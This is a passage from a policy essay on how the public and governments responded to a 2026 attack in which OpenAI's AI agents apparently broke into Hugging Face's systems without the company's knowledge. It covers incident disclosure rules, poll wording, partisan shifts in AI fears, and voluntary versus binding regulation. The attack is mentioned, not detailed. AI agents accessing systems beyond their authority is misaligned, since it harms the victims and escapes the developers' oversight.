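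A related dispute is whether existing law covers such an attack, which could make new rules unnecessary. Breaking into a company's computers was a crime long before 2026, but computer-crime law usually depends on whether a person intended to gain access, and OpenAI did not initially know that its agents had done so. A company can also be liable for carelessness, but a court decides that after the damage, when the company may have far too little money to pay for a catastrophe.

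Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. Nobody seems to have asked this question before July, so the attack may have raised the second figure. Still, after the attack most people were more concerned about a danger it had not illustrated. A politician who followed public opinion might concentrate on criminals and terrorists and change little about how companies test their own systems.

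### Eighty-four days of silence

People can't respond to a warning sign they don't know about, however alarming it is. The public could argue about the Hugging Face attack because it heard about it within days. On 18 June, there was a breach of the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Australia's government didn't learn of it until 10 September, 84 days later, so the public had no chance to debate it in the meantime.

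The Medicare breach came 23 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. If the Australian government had heard about the breach within three days, as the public did with Hugging Face, officials would have had almost three weeks before the second attack to ask whether other systems were at risk. They might have done nothing, but the delay meant they had no chance to decide. If AI's dangers doubled every 89 days, the fastest rate considered earlier, they would have almost doubled between the breach and the government learning of it.

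The contrast also shows a weakness of voluntary disclosure. Hugging Face was the victim, so it had less to be ashamed of than a company whose own system caused the harm, and its customers needed to know whether their data was safe. Someone who discovers an incident that embarrasses only themselves has a good reason to keep quiet. Incidents that become public are therefore a biased sample, and the count of them could fall because companies had become more secretive.

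Some governments already require reports. A law California passed in September 2025 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. But the law defines these incidents narrowly. For example, an incident in which a developer loses control of a model qualifies on that ground only if somebody dies or is injured. A break-in that hurts nobody might not qualify, although it could be a better warning than an injury because it comes earlier. The state can also keep the reports confidential, which protects trade secrets but does little to inform voters.

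A better rule would require a company to report promptly to the government of any country its system had affected, and to publish a summary once publication would no longer help attackers. The drawback is that companies would report more trivial incidents, and the public might get used to the reports. Officials could limit this by publishing serious cases separately, as long as they decided beforehand what counted as serious.

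### One fear, five questions

Pollsters have often asked Americans whether AI might destroy humanity, and the answers vary so much that a campaigner or an AI company could find a figure to support almost any argument. The Blaze reported the Politico poll in the table, and CNA reported the Reuters/Ipsos poll. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports the ABC poll, and Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports the poll by the magazine The Argument.

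| Poll in 2026 | People asked | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | US adults | They are very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, ended 5 October | 3,526 registered voters | AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | 62% |
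| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October | 2,545 adults | AI's growth brings a high risk of human extinction | 33% |
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |

The share in the last row is nearly three times the share in the first, but most of that difference probably comes from the questions rather than from more Americans becoming frightened over the summer. A person can be somewhat concerned about something they consider unlikely, as many airline passengers are about a crash.

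The share of people giving strong answers varies less between polls. In the Quinnipiac survey, 38% were very concerned. In the Politico survey, 37% called the destruction of humanity almost certain or a significant risk, and in the ABC poll, 33% chose "high risk". About a third of Americans therefore seem to regard the danger as serious, while roughly another third have a milder worry that they report or not depending on how the question is worded.

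People may also answer such questions without having thought much about them. In an October 2025 survey of 1,770 adults by Yahoo and YouGov, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Yet 63% thought AI was likely to become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it, according to Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025). These figures add up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents called both outcomes likely. Some may have imagined an AI that is hard to control but no smarter than people, but many were probably just expressing unease.

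Polls about slowing AI down are also hard to compare. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported a 2023 poll in which 72% of voters wanted slower development and 8% wanted it faster. In September 2026, 55% told Reuters/Ipsos that slowing down would be a good thing. It would be strange if the attack had made people less cautious, so the gap may come from differences between the polls. They gave people different choices, and the 2023 poll was for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution.

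### Did opinion change after July?

We can tell whether the attack changed many minds only if pollsters asked the same question in the same words before and after it. Quinnipiac asked both times whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the result from before the attack, based on a survey of 1,397 adults on 19–23 March.

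| Question | Before July 2026 | After July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 | 53% in September |
| AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future (Reuters/Ipsos, voters) | About 62% in August 2025 | 62% in October |
| The government should not use AI to choose military targets (Reuters/Ipsos, voters) | 49% in August 2025 | 57% in October |
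| Concerned that AI will end humanity (YouGov, liberals) | 42% in 2023 | 61% in September |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity (YouGov, conservatives) | 45% in 2023 | 44% in September |

The Quinnipiac polls are the best test because the last two were only six months apart. The share expecting more harm had risen by 11 points in the year before the attack but did not rise afterwards. The March survey had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If September's was similar, chance could easily produce a difference of up to about 5 points in either direction, so the polls could have missed a small effect but probably not another 11-point rise.

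This question could miss some of the fear, because an attack by one company's agents on another company may frighten people about the future without making them expect harm in their daily lives. The Reuters/Ipsos question about humankind is more relevant, and the answers to it showed no change either. But the two polls were 14 months apart, so fear could have fallen before the attack and risen again after it.

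Two other results suggest some change in opinion. Reuters/Ipsos found that 39% of 1,277 adults in September thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August, according to *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). That was the highest figure since Reuters/Ipsos began asking the question in March, but a 3-point difference between polls of this size could be chance, and both polls came after the attack. Opposition to military targeting by AI rose more, but that may have more to do with war than with Hugging Face.

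The clearest change is in which political side worries more about AI. In a Reuters poll of May 2023, 70% of Trump voters and 60% of Biden voters said AI threatened humanity, according to HotHardware's *Most Americans Fear AI Is A Threat To Humanity*. By September 2026 the order had reversed. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks very serious. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that the reversal came from liberals, whose concern grew by 19 points while concern among conservatives stayed almost the same.

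Grace warned about this kind of political split. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", which may have discouraged some of his supporters from expressing concern. The split does not yet prevent agreement on rules, since 61% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats told Reuters/Ipsos that they wanted stricter regulation. The Politico poll found similar support for a pause, between 45% and 51%, in the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, according to IRTAFAX's Ukrainian-language report *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026).

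The polls give little sign that the attack greatly increased public fear. They are consistent with people having formed their opinions earlier, through products they used and news about jobs. The same pattern appears in Britain, where the Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026) found that the share of adults who disagreed that AI would benefit them rose from 14% in November 2023 to 20% in August 2025 and 27% in June 2026. The share who expected to benefit hardly changed. Most of the new pessimists seem to have had no firm view previously, and they became pessimistic before the attack.

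### Jobs, electricity bills and worried executives

Fear for jobs may well explain the rise before July. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70% in Quinnipiac surveys, while the share who expected AI to do harm rose from 44% to 55%. The share of workers who worried about their own jobs rose from 21% to 30%. Something else, such as more news about AI in general, could have caused these increases, so they do not prove that fear of unemployment turned people against the technology.

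By October, 84% of voters in the Reuters/Ipsos survey saw AI as a threat to American workers, compared with 60% for illegal immigration. This supports the advice of Trippenbach and colleagues that campaigners should talk about jobs. But people seem to expect the harm to fall more on others than on themselves. In the ABC poll, 57% of Americans called AI bad for society, while 49% called it bad for them personally. Someone who thinks their own job is safe may agree with the warnings but have little reason to protest.

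Data centres give people something local to object to. In March, 65% of Americans opposed building one in their community, and 24% supported it. When Quinnipiac offered the opponents three reasons, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Fear of AI itself was not one of the options, so the poll doesn't show how many opponents felt it. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* argues that opposition to data centres and fear of extinction are separate, but it offers no survey of people who hold both views.

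People's reasons for opposing data centres may matter less for policy than for understanding the public. A ban on new data centres would slow AI development whether its supporters were worried about extinction or their water bills. But a movement built on local costs might be satisfied if companies built the data centres in the desert and paid for their own power stations, even though the AI systems would be just as dangerous.

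Statements by company leaders make the September polls especially hard to interpret. Politico's pollsters began work the day after Amodei published his call for a slower pace, and 69% of the people in the September Reuters/Ipsos survey had followed news about AI companies asking for slower development. Respondents had heard about the attack, the resignation of a worried Anthropic researcher and the executives' warnings, all within about two months. To separate these influences, pollsters would have to randomly assign people to read about one of them and not the others.

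AI executives may be unusually persuasive when they warn about AI because they seem to be speaking against their own interests. But 74% of Americans said in a Quinnipiac poll that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Some people may hear these warnings as honest admissions, and others as advertisements for how powerful the product is.

### A danger that few voters ranked highly

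Before the attack, fear of extinction had almost no effect on what voters ranked as important. In the survey that Jain reported, 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI that highly, which leaves about 2% who did both. Most of the 6% must therefore have had other reasons for ranking AI highly.

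If people really believed a technology would probably kill everyone, we might expect them to care about it more than taxes. Perhaps they did not mean the answer literally, or thought the danger was too far away to matter at the next election. They may also have felt powerless. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times, worried mainly about losing his job to self-driving trucks, but also mentioned *The Terminator*. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said.

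Voters who want action have no obvious party to vote for. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of Americans disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, yet few thought either main party was better on the issue. Politicians can ignore a danger that worries most voters if none of those voters will switch parties over it.

By early October, AI had become a significant issue in the November elections, according to CNA, and 56% of voters in the Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted limits on building data centres. That figure doesn't measure how far AI had risen among voters' priorities, because people can support limits without ranking AI above other issues. It also doesn't show that voters were thinking about catastrophe, since they could want the same limits because of their electricity bills.

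### Pledges and laws

Governments have adopted several measures since 2023, but only some of them oblige a company to do anything.

| Measure | Date | Did it bind companies? | What it required or promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pledges to the White House | July 2023 | No | Outside testing before release |
| US executive order | October 2023 | Yes, until its repeal in January 2025 | Reports of safety tests |
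| Bletchley declaration | November 2023 | No | Cooperation between governments |
| European Union's AI Act | 2024 | Yes, in stages | Risk assessments and incident reports for the most powerful models |
| California's frontier AI law | September 2025 | Yes | Published safety plans and incident reports |
| White House accord | September 2026 | No | Safety principles and independent auditors |

All three binding measures in the table came before the attack on Hugging Face, which is evidence against the view that only harm can produce regulation. The effect of a warning shot also seems limited, at least in the short run, since the most prominent American response to the attack was weaker on paper than the order Trump had revoked. This may be unsurprising given the eight conditions discussed earlier, because the attack was early and plainly involved AI but frightened few people viscerally.

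Under the voluntary accord, an auditor who finds a serious fault may still embarrass a company into fixing it, and a later law could make the same audits compulsory. But the companies could also use the accord to argue that Congress need not act. The public seems to prefer requirements. In the September Quinnipiac survey, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if the standards slowed development, and 9% were opposed.

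Congress had not agreed on any such law by early October. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, but the House of Representatives was in recess until November, so it could not vote in the weeks after the accord when attention was greatest. Some of the delay therefore came from the legislative calendar and had nothing to do with whether politicians believed the evidence.

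The attack on Hugging Face could still lead to a law. Congress took about 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act after the Exxon Valdez accident, and the same interval after the attack would end in December 2027. Barnett's forecast of American rules for detecting deception in AI extends to 2035. But a law passed that late in response to the events of 2026 would regulate systems very different from the agents that caused them.
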